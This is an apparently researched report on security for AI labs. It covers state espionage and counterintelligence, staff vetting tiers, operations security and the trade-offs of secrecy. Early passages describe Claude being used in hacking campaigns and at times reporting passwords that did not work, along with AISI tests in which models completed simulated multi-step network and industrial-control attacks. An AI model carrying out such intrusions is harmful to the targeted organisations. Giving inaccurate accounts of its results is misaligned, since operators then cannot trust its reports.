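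If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work and people had to check its results. The group also used mostly standard tools and succeeded in only a few cases. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, whereas Volt Typhoon works slowly and quietly.

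A state could avoid leaving a developer such a detailed record by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

AI also helps less skilled attackers. The CyberWire reported that an AI-assisted campaign compromised hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, a common example of the equipment Volt Typhoon exploits. Amazon's researchers attributed the campaign to a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills, who mostly relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages.

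The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far models can get by themselves in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May a newer version of Mythos completed the attack in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before.

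Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More importantly, nobody was defending these networks. AISI gave the model access at the start, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The tests therefore measure whether a model can carry out a long attack, but provide little evidence of whether it could stay hidden for months. A real utility may also run old, undocumented equipment that is harder to understand than a simulation.

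But many small utilities don't have much of a defence either, and Littleton's intruders went unnoticed without any known help from AI. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a real company, in July. More capable models have come out since AISI's spring tests, so those results are better treated as a minimum. In the near term, states and criminals will probably be able to attack many more small targets. Basic measures such as installing updates promptly and separating networks would still stop many of those attacks.

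### The drone strikes in the Gulf

A state can stop a data centre without hacking anything. Swarztrauber attributes the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf to Iran, which was then at war with the United States. Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and cut power to its equipment, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

An isolated network and carefully vetted staff would not have protected those buildings. Secrecy wouldn't have helped much either, because a large data centre, its power lines and its cooling plant are visible from space, even if the company doesn't disclose which models run there.

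Cloud companies normally store data at several nearby sites so that one fire or power cut doesn't stop the service. An attacker with enough drones can hit more than one site. Copies in another country would be safer from attack, though not from theft. Otherwise, protection depends on location, stronger buildings, spare equipment and air defence, and companies have to rely on governments for air defence.

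## How counterintelligence finds infiltration

Access controls do little against a spy who already has permission, or who has stolen the login of someone who does. Counterintelligence officers instead start with the adversary, asking what a foreign intelligence service wants from a company, how it has pursued similar targets, and what traces it would leave if it had already got in.

Counterintelligence agencies may also leave an operation running after they find it. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who invited Western engineers to give talks, had been cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation. When the FBI found out, it persuaded the engineer to keep writing to Xu and to send him material that the company had approved. In April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer, and police arrested Xu there. If GE had dismissed the engineer, Xu would probably have found another one.

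The United States later sent Xu home in a prisoner exchange. In NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026), former CIA analyst Emily Harding says the best result is sometimes to trace a network to its source and trade its members "for something you want even more".

Watching a spy is risky because the spy keeps working. In 2001 the FBI spent months following Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba, partly to identify her contacts. It arrested her ten days after the 11 September attacks because she was about to see plans for the war in Afghanistan. An AI company that wants to watch a suspect should first make sure the suspect can't reach the model weights, since a thief needs to copy them only once.

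### From threat assessment to removal

Counterintelligence begins with a threat assessment, which identifies what a rival lacks and who could supply it. For example, a state that can't buy enough chips would want methods that save computing power. Perhaps thirty engineers in a company of 5,000 know those methods well, so those engineers need the most protection.

Before giving someone access, the company vets them by checking their identity, work history, finances and outside ties. A determined liar can still get through. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

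Once people have access, the company monitors how they use it, comparing each person with their own past behaviour and with colleagues in similar jobs. This monitoring draws on more than computer records. The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes government guidance that some insider crimes follow a pattern of resentment and conflict at work, so its insider-threat programme involves lawyers and human resources as well as security staff.

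Colleagues notice things that logs don't record. In 1996 a co-worker told a security official that he suspected Montes was under Cuban influence. The official interviewed her, found nothing to act on and put the report on file. Four years later the official heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and realised that it might be her. Staff are more likely to come forward if they trust the company not to ruin innocent colleagues or punish people who report being approached by a stranger.

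Physical sweeps look for hidden devices. A radio scanner can find a microphone that is transmitting, but a recorder that only stores sound gives off no such signal. Another kind of detector reacts to electronic components even when they are switched off. It would also react to a television, so it might not have picked out the recorder behind the television at OpenAI, and someone still has to look behind the furniture during a sweep.

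A decoy is a fake document, password or chat channel that nobody has an honest reason to open. Rippling, an American payroll-software company, used one in 2025 when it suspected that an employee was spying for its competitor Deel. Rippling's lawyers sent Deel's leaders a letter about an invented chat channel, and within hours the employee searched for it. He later said in a sworn statement that Deel had paid him. Deel denied wrongdoing. Decoys produce few false alarms, although curious staff and automatic search tools sometimes open them. They are less useful against a spy who takes only material they need to read for their job.

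Network threat hunters assume that an intruder is already inside and search for the traces one would leave. For example, Volt Typhoon keeps returning to steal new passwords, so a hunter might check who made each recent copy of the password database. This can reveal intruders who use no malware. But hunters find only what they think to look for, so a hunt that finds nothing doesn't prove that the network is clean.

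Investigators then test the innocent explanations. In the 1990s a CIA officer named Brian Kelley fitted the FBI's profile of a Russian spy, and the FBI was so sure of his guilt that the CIA suspended him for well over a year. The real spy was Robert Hanssen, one of the FBI's own agents. The FBI identified him after paying a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for direct evidence, a Russian intelligence file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

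The last step is to stop the spy. A prosecution can take years and expose the government's sources as well as the company's secrets. Quieter options include dismissing the employee, cancelling a visa or expelling a diplomat. But a dismissed employee can apply to another laboratory, which may hear nothing about the case. Companies already share data about distillation, but sharing suspicions about named employees could make an innocent person unemployable across the industry.

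### Combining technical and human evidence

Suppose an engineer's account copies 400 files late on a Friday. The cyber team can tell which files were copied, which laptop requested them and where they went, but not whether the engineer was catching up on work. A counterintelligence team may know that the engineer just returned from a paid conference, and that a foreign intelligence service uses the organiser as a cover. Neither the copying nor the trip means much alone, but together they justify a closer look.

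Routine records can reveal more when they are compared. Badge records showed Ding at Google's office on days when he was in China, and comparing them with his logins or travel might have revealed the discrepancy.

The two teams should agree in advance who decides whether to cut off access. They can sometimes compromise by leaving a suspicious account open and quietly moving the valuable files out of its reach.

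AI may help with this work. DiMolfetta reports that Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that AI makes new kinds of analysis possible for detecting human spies. But a tool that searches more records can also find many more innocent coincidences.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are foreign agents, and the company has a test that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test would flag four or five agents and about 50 innocent employees, so anyone it flags is about 92% likely to be innocent.

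This happens because honest employees outnumber agents by 999 to 1. Most of the flagged people would be agents only if the false-alarm rate fell below 0.09%. Real tests can do much worse than the one in this example. In 2003 the US National Research Council estimated that, in a hypothetical organisation with 10 spies among 10,000 staff, a lie-detector test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

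The test would flag about 50 people even if the company had no agents, so the number of alarms is very weak evidence for or against infiltration.

A second test of equal accuracy would narrow the 54 down to about four agents and an average of 0.5 innocent people, but only if the two tests make different mistakes. If one flags people for travelling to China and the other flags them for having contacts there, the tests largely measure the same thing.

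Acting on every alarm would also require far too many staff. Harding told NPR that watching a suspected spy around the clock takes a lot of people. If six people follow a suspect at a time and each works 40 hours a week, one suspect requires about 25 people, and 54 suspects require about 1,360. An alarm should therefore lead first to simple checks, such as asking whether the person's job explains the downloads, and nobody should lose their job over it.

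The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage* calls for AI-driven vetting because there are too many foreign researchers for ordinary screening. AI might well speed up the work, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it would still produce the same 50 false alarms.

Screening by nationality has a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from a rival state, and four of the five agents are among them. Employees from that state would be 16 times as likely to be agents as the rest of the staff, yet 996 of them would be innocent. If the company excluded all 1,000, it would lose 249 innocent people for each agent it removed, and would still employ the fifth agent.

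Using nationality only to decide whom to test is easier to defend. Testing only those 1,000 people would flag three or four agents and about 10 innocent employees, so about a quarter of the alarms would be correct instead of a twelfth. However, the example assumes that the company knows how agents are distributed. Nobody does, and past cases are a poor guide. A foreign service that knew the rule could also recruit from the other 4,000, and Ames, Hanssen and Montes were all American citizens.

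### The SL5 Standard's staff tiers

The SL5 Standard assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to how much access it gives to the most important models and the systems that protect them. A company would review these assignments at least once a year. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form.

| Tier | Main checks and obligations |
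|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks, account audits, a confidentiality agreement |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also gives advance notice of travel and accepts that critical operations need two people's approval; interviewers speak to the employee and to referees |
| SenL-5 | Also accepts intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving; may enter the most secure areas without an escort, but never alone |

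The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Because these intervals differ so little, most of the extra protection at the highest level has to come from the interviews, the monitoring and the rule against working alone.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the most capable states. A company can use only sources legally open to it and can't check applicants against classified intelligence. The draft also leaves open how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws would allow the monitoring in states such as California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters.

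A company can't obtain government clearances for its staff on its own. RAND explains that a government agency must sponsor each applicant, and the applicant's work must require classified information. The SL5 Task Force is developing two alternatives. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff. This would provide the strongest assurance but might require a new law. The other is the five-tier system, which companies could run themselves, preferably with some information from the government.

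Government vetting has its own drawbacks. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a partnership that relied on them could exclude many of the researchers who make the models. Vetting also sometimes fails to catch spies. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes all held clearances while spying for foreign governments.

### Companies and American agencies

AI companies have started to hire people who did counterintelligence work for the government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has reportedly hired from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need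 approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

Anthropic also told investors that people with false identities had tried to get jobs there. The filing describes these attempts as past events, not just as some of the many possible risks that companies tend to list, and a false statement could create legal trouble. Anthropic didn't say how many applicants there were or who sent them.

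Former intelligence officers bring experience, but they leave behind their access to current intelligence and their legal powers. For those, a company has to turn to several agencies:

- The FBI leads counterintelligence investigations inside the United States and can obtain warrants to search homes and intercept calls.
- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most federal background checks and oversees security at companies cleared for classified work. It has little say over an AI company's other work.
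- The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it may learn of an operation before the victim does. Its AI Security Center, founded in 2023, also publishes advice for developers.

At the July hearing, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said the government had to rethink counterintelligence because it no longer held all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies. DiMolfetta adds that the White House has told agencies to help protect American AI but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its orders on quantum computing.

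In later testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith argues that the US government has no systematic way to notice when a young company becomes valuable enough for foreign spies to target. He proposes giving companies that cross this "counterintelligence threshold" a named official to call, threat intelligence and voluntary security assessments. A known contact could save time in an emergency. The manager of the Littleton utility, for example, lost a weekend because he thought the FBI's warning might be a scam.

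The Super Intelligence Force might coordinate this work. Trump formed it in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has warned companies about espionage. But according to Frudd in The Epoch Times, the force's first meeting led to a plan to implement September's voluntary accord, a study of risks, several committees and regular reports on jobs. None of these is specifically about counterintelligence, though one of the committees may take it up.

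### The dispute over FBI capacity

Five people familiar with the FBI's work told NPR that counterintelligence squads in many of its 56 field offices are only 50 to 60% staffed, and that several offices have half as many squads as before. They said local chiefs had moved agents and analysts to immigration and violent crime, which the leadership treats as more urgent, although no order had gone out to cut counterintelligence. The FBI also dismissed five agents and a supervisor who worked on Iranian threats, days before the United States went to war with Iran.

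Marcus's *‘Patel needs to wake up’* reports that the FBI reassigned roughly a quarter of its agents to immigration cases, and up to 40% in some large offices. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* gives a similar figure, from data that Senator Mark Warner obtained from the FBI, and says the White House proposed cutting the bureau's budget by more than $500 million. Marcus draws partly on The Bulwark's interviews, so the two articles are not fully independent.

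The FBI called NPR's account false and said its counterintelligence task forces have grown to more than 1,500 people, including staff from other agencies and local police. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the FBI had arrested more Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean spies under him than ever before. NPR could not verify that claim. In July the bureau announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% rise in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026).

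Both sides could be partly right. The task forces include people who don't work for the FBI, so they can grow while the FBI's own squads shrink. Arrests can rise while capacity falls, because they often complete investigations that began years earlier. The critics' staffing figures come from anonymous sources, but they measure capacity more directly than the FBI's arrest count does. The House Intelligence Committee (2026), which has a Republican chairman, also referred to "significant gaps in the federal counterintelligence posture" when it announced a separate hearing on what individual states are doing. A loss of capacity seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

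The administration has also ended the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments founded in 2023 to stop rivals from illegally acquiring sensitive technology. The strike force had coordinated the case against Ding. Ordinary prosecutors can still bring such cases, but they may find it harder to connect a suspicious export with a suspicious employee.

A House bill would make the director of national intelligence the lead on counterintelligence, and Marcus reports that the FBI strongly opposed it. A single leader could connect cases across agencies, but moving responsibility would take up the time of specialists who are already scarce.

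### Britain and China

In Britain, MI5 investigates foreign spies, and the police make any arrests. MI5's head said in October 2025 that the number of people it was investigating for state threats had risen by 35% in a year. MI5's National Protective Security Authority advises companies and universities on vetting, building security and suspicious approaches online, so even a small company can get help before anything has gone wrong.

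China's Ministry of State Security both spies abroad and hunts spies at home. In July 2023 a revised law widened the definition of espionage to include obtaining any documents or data related to national security. The ministry uses social media to urge the public to report suspicious behaviour, and the authorities pay rewards for useful tips. Because there are few spies among more than a billion people, these appeals will produce many false alarms.

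Outsiders can rarely check the results of counterintelligence investigations. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of Astellas, a Japanese drug company, to three and a half years in prison for espionage, but the authorities published little about what he had done. A conviction after a closed trial is much weaker evidence of espionage than one after an open trial.

### Foreign staff and the China Initiative

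In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators urged the Energy Department to expel Chinese nationals from its laboratories, according to The Washington Times (2026). They feared that thousands of such workers and visitors could compromise the government's main AI research programme.

Citizenship is a poor measure of the leverage a foreign state has over someone. The security case for screening by citizenship has some force, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work, and the authorities can put pressure on relatives in China. But a naturalised American may also have parents in Shanghai, and an American-born engineer may have large debts. Asking about family ties and money would identify more of the relevant risk than checking citizenship.

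The United States would also lose a lot of talent if it excluded Chinese researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Most leading Chinese researchers who work in America seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Researchers whom American companies turned away could take their skills to Chinese companies.

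The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the main recent test of organising investigations around one country. MIT Technology Review examined it in December 2021 and found 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade-secret theft and spying for a state. Many others concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or jobs.

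About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. That figure somewhat understates the programme's success, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were abroad. The programme had real successes, including Xu's conviction, but several cases against academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT a year after his arrest.

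The department ended the initiative after a review. The official in charge said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under this name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. A survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States, published in 2023, found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower, but the harm would be considerable even if they were half as large.

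The argument has continued since. Small Wars Journal's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026) lists John C. Yang, whose civil-rights group had campaigned against the initiative, as a witness at the June 2026 House hearing where David Shedd warned of Chinese theft. Feith wants much stronger action against Chinese espionage, but he recommends that companies look at conduct, privileged access, undisclosed ties and unusual activity, and doesn't list nationality. That seems the better approach, partly because investigators need help from the people foreign services try to recruit. The GE engineer who helped the FBI catch Xu, for example, was born in China.

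## Operations security and what it costs

Operations security (OPSEC) is a method for finding the small public facts that give secrets away, and for deciding which of them to hide.

### Purple Dragon and the five steps

The American military developed operations security in Vietnam, where its bombing was doing less damage than expected. The National Security Agency's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), an in-house history, says that in December 1966 two North Vietnamese radio stations broadcast alerts before 34% of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. American officers doubted that the enemy had broken their best codes or had enough spies to learn of every raid. They suspected their own forces were giving the raids away, and a team codenamed Purple Dragon studied the operations step by step, as the enemy would.

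One likely source was routine air-traffic paperwork. International rules required a flight plan whenever an aircraft passed from one control centre to another, and the centres then broadcast its route, altitude and timing to their neighbours. After the military acted on the team's advice, the share of strikes that prompted alerts from the two stations fell to 5% by April 1967, and those alerts gave less than half an hour's warning. Such a large drop suggests that the changes helped, though the enemy may have used other channels that the Americans didn't hear.

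The team could do much less for the fighter-bombers that attacked North Vietnam, because enemy radar could detect them as they approached. The team considered changing how the refuelling aircraft communicated, but decided that this would complicate refuelling and barely shorten the enemy's warning.

President Reagan extended the method across the government in January 1988. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 298* (1988), or NSDD 298, told agencies with significant national security work to set up formal OPSEC programmes. It warned that a rival could piece together secrets from unclassified traces of "routine administrative, physical, or technical actions". The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a guide from the body that trained those agencies, says the method suits research as well as combat. It has five steps:

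1. Identify the critical information, the few facts that would seriously harm the project if a rival learned them.
2. Analyse the threats: who wants those facts, and what they are able to collect.
3. Look for vulnerabilities by tracing how the work really happens and noting what an outsider could observe.
4. Assess the risk by weighing the harm from losing a fact, and the chance that a rival will collect and use it, against the cost of hiding it.
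5. Apply countermeasures, then keep checking whether they work.

### An invented company prepares a training run

Tarnbrook, a fictional AI company, plans to start training its largest model in March. It will use 100,000 chips at a new data centre and a new method that makes models better at long tasks. Its critical information is the method, the start date, the early test results and the release plan.

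A competitor mostly reads public sources, hoping to time its own release and hire away the team. A foreign intelligence service can also send people to conferences and hack hotels, and it wants to know when the finished weights will exist and who will have access to them.

Tarnbrook then lists what each of them could see.

| Public fact | What it suggests alone | What it adds to the rest |
|---|---|---|
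| A filed contract for 200 megawatts from February | Somebody is building a big data centre | Room for about 100,000 chips, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling |
| Job advertisements for engineers who have run huge training clusters, to start by January | The company is growing | The site is for training, and the run is close |
| A conference talk on keeping models reliable during long tasks | One researcher's interests | The probable subject of the new method |
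| Weekly staff flights to a small airport near the site | Ordinary business trips | Which engineers matter most |

Suppose a competitor initially sees a 10% chance that Tarnbrook will start a very large run this spring, and that each of these four signs is three times as likely if it will as if it won't. One sign raises the estimate to 25%, and all four together raise it to 90%. The 90% figure is somewhat too high, because the signs aren't independent. A company opening a data centre to serve customers would also buy power, hire engineers and send staff to the site.

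The method deserves the most protection, since a rival could use it in every later model. Removing it from the talk would do little harm, though the speaker would lose some credit. Making job advertisements vaguer is also easy, but they may attract less suitable applicants. The power contract is a public record, and hiding it would achieve little because the building is visible. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff says that when a fact can't be hidden at a reasonable cost, the manager must accept the loss or cancel the project. Tarnbrook would accept that rivals know the size of its site.

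NSDD 298 also allows deception. A company has less freedom to deceive than an army does, because lying to investors or regulators about its plans could be illegal.

Going silent can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. His inference was correct, though Moscow had already learned of British bomb research from its spies. Tarnbrook should therefore send its researcher to the conference with a duller talk instead of cancelling at the last minute.

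### What can be hidden

Outsiders already track large data centres from space. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, launched a public database of them in November 2025. Its researchers count and measure the cooling fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat each site can remove, and infer how much power it can use. They also consult permits and company announcements. The first version covered 13 American sites, which Epoch estimated held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide.

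Fans can run at different speeds, so Epoch cautioned that an estimate based on them alone could be wrong by a factor of two. For Tarnbrook's site, that would mean a range of 50,000 to 200,000 chips. The power contract would narrow the range considerably. But neither source would show which model was running, how Tarnbrook trained it or how well it performed.

Training methods, test results and plans are easier to hide because they exist only in the company's files and its employees' heads. But some methods don't stay secret for long after a product goes on sale. RAND notes that outsiders easily noticed and copied the idea of models that reason before they answer, though a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

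### Logos, whiteboards and compartments

AI companies already use some simple OPSEC measures. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint, OpenAI tells its staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. Constantin writes that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI also has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published evidence of how much these measures help. The measures cost little money, and wiping a whiteboard takes little time away from research.

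Dividing research into compartments is more burdensome. RAND illustrates this with an invented company whose training team has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the method depends on the mix of training data. With no security rules, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves it on her laptop.

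At the second of RAND's five security levels for insights, Chen asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader for a summary. At the third level, each project has a codeword, and the system logs the summary and raises an alert because the two projects have never exchanged information. At the fourth, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her as the source if it leaked.

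At RAND's fifth security level, a researcher with a question for another project doesn't know who works on it. She submits her question through administrators. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her project on a storage device under a two-person rule. RAND also says staff may have to live on site.

These compartments would greatly limit what a spy in Chen's team could take. They would also make it harder for Chen to have a useful idea about the training method, because she would never see it. RAND doesn't estimate how much time this would lose, and its experts disagreed about whether the protection is worth it.

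As a rough calculation, suppose compartments slow a company's research by 10%, or about 1.2 months a year. Suppose also that a serious leak would move a rival forward by six months, and that the company considers a month of its own delay as bad as a month of the rival's gain. The compartments are then worthwhile only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a leak by more than 20 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible for a company that leading intelligence services are targeting, but not for most others.

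### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build an atomic bomb, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. He thought this protected secrets and kept scientists focused on their own tasks.

Some of the scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that without compartments, his colleagues would have realised about 18 months sooner that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Szilard had fought Groves over secrecy for years and his estimate can't be tested, so it is only an informed guess. But Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, partly abandoned the policy, which gives his view some support. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists discussed one another's problems, despite Groves's misgivings.

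Compartments also endangered the plant at Oak Ridge that enriched the uranium. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, Army officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics. Feynman told the story decades later and liked a good anecdote, but it shows how a safety problem can go unnoticed when the people who understand it and the people handling the material are in different compartments.

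Meanwhile, Soviet agents infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos and gave it to Moscow. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist also at Los Alamos, passed on secrets too. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the American army, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, a job that took him through many parts of the site. Compartments can't stop people from leaking what they need to know for their own work, and support staff like Koval often have to move between compartments.

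Still, the compartments probably limited the damage. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who knew much less about the project, gave the Soviets only crude sketches. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which it tested in August 1949. If more people had known as much as Fuchs, the Soviets might have had more sources like him. An AI company could reasonably compartmentalize its most valuable methods in the same way, while making sure that safety staff can see across the compartments.

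### Costs to outsiders

Secrecy can slow a whole field as well as the organisation that imposes it. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 patent applications that the American government kept secret during the Second World War. The secrecy seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but it also held back later inventions that would have built on it.

Secrecy also makes safety claims harder to check. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some important papers by six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had also blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals. A person close to DeepMind denied that it suppresses research on security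 flaws. If the employee is right, rules meant to protect trade secrets also kept an unflattering result from the public.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions, so the scores aren't fully comparable, and companies keep quiet for many reasons besides the threat of spies. A company can reduce the harm from secrecy by letting outside testers examine its models in confidence, though the public then has to trust the testers.

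Secrecy about a breach may also deprive other companies of a warning. In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reportedly because no customer data was involved and it thought the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. Even if OpenAI was right about the hacker, other laboratories lost more than a year when they could have checked their own forums. By contrast, when FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor, it quickly published signs that other victims could look for.

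Secrecy also weakens public oversight. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres there used, arguing that this was a trade secret. After about a year of litigation, the city released the figures, which showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water. A rival might learn something about the data centres' capacity from the figures, but residents needed them to decide whether the city should let Google expand.

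Employees are another source of oversight. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to agree never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. RAND's security levels include whistleblower protection from the second level up, so a company can guard its methods without silencing people who report danger.

### Whether publishing mostly helps rivals

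The usual argument for secrecy is that a leading company gives away more than it gains when it publishes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined this in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* and thought that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, because useful techniques would spread faster. Publishing also helps a company hire better people, because good researchers want to publish, and taking part in open research helps it understand and use other people's discoveries.

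Bostrom was less sure about the long-term effects of openness, partly because sharing code and science could tighten a race between developers. He was more positive about developers being open about their safety methods and goals. His analysis relies on reasoning more than data, and he called it preliminary.

Later experience supports parts of the argument for secrecy. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and released ChatGPT before Google had a comparable product. Google benefited from publishing too, but it also helped its competitors greatly. RAND describes the transformer's central idea as compact and easy to transfer, so rivals with their own chips and engineers needed little more than the paper.

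Keeping a technique secret may delay competitors only briefly, however. OpenAI revealed little about its training methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Just over four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, although it may have learned something from o1's answers. Its decision to publish also suggests that openness can suit a company that is catching up, because publishing attracts attention and recruits, and the company has less of a lead to lose.

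In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford, examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They argued that this depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway and whether defenders can act on it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the vendor can fix it. Some harmful uses of AI have no such fix, so Shevlane and Dafoe warned against simply copying the disclosure practices of computer security.

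The claim that publishing mostly helps rivals is strongest when a leading developer has a compact, widely useful technique that others are unlikely to find soon. It is weak for warnings about attacks and for most safety methods, because a company usually benefits when other developers avoid accidents that could discredit the whole industry.

### What to conceal and what to disclose

RAND takes no position on which insights companies should share, but it says they should consider how much harm an insight could enable and how likely others are to discover it independently. Together with Bostrom's distinctions and the cost-benefit step in OPSEC, this supports the rule of thumb that a company should conceal a fact if it would substantially help a rival or attacker who can't observe it or soon discover it, and if outsiders don't need it to protect themselves or check the company's claims. Facts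 that fail any of these tests are rarely worth much effort to hide.

Disclosure decisions are hardest when outsiders need a fact that a rival could also exploit. If Tarnbrook's tests show that its new model can break into corporate networks, the public should know, but the working attacks should go only to the affected companies and trusted testers. Tarnbrook should keep its training method secret and review that decision every few months, as rivals catch up. If a fake recruiter approaches one of its engineers, Tarnbrook should tell the other laboratories that week.

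## Misjudging a rival's capabilities

When companies and governments hide what their AI can do, their rivals have to guess. A bad guess can do harm even if nobody has stolen or sabotaged anything, because governments set budgets, export rules and military plans based on what they think their rivals have.

In *War and Misperception* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Jervis uses "misperception" to mean wrong inferences about another state, wrong forecasts of what an action will lead to, and wrong expectations of how others will react. He also separates errors about capability, meaning what a rival can do, from errors about intention, meaning what it wants to do. For example, an observer misjudges a Chinese laboratory's capability by thinking it is two months behind when it is eight months behind, and its intention by thinking it is building a weapon when it is building a shopping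 assistant.

Intentions are usually harder to judge than capabilities. A satellite can photograph a missile site, but a plan may exist only in a few leaders' heads and can change overnight. Jervis warns that historians sometimes can't establish a state's intentions even when all its records are open.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He argued that because nobody stands above states to protect them, each state gathers power for its own safety. This makes the others less secure, so they gather more power too. This can happen even if none of them wants to attack.

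Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, explains why good intentions don't resolve the security dilemma. A government that is certain its rival is peaceful today can't be certain it will be peaceful in ten years, and can't guarantee its own future behaviour either. He argued in 1978 that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because a model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software.

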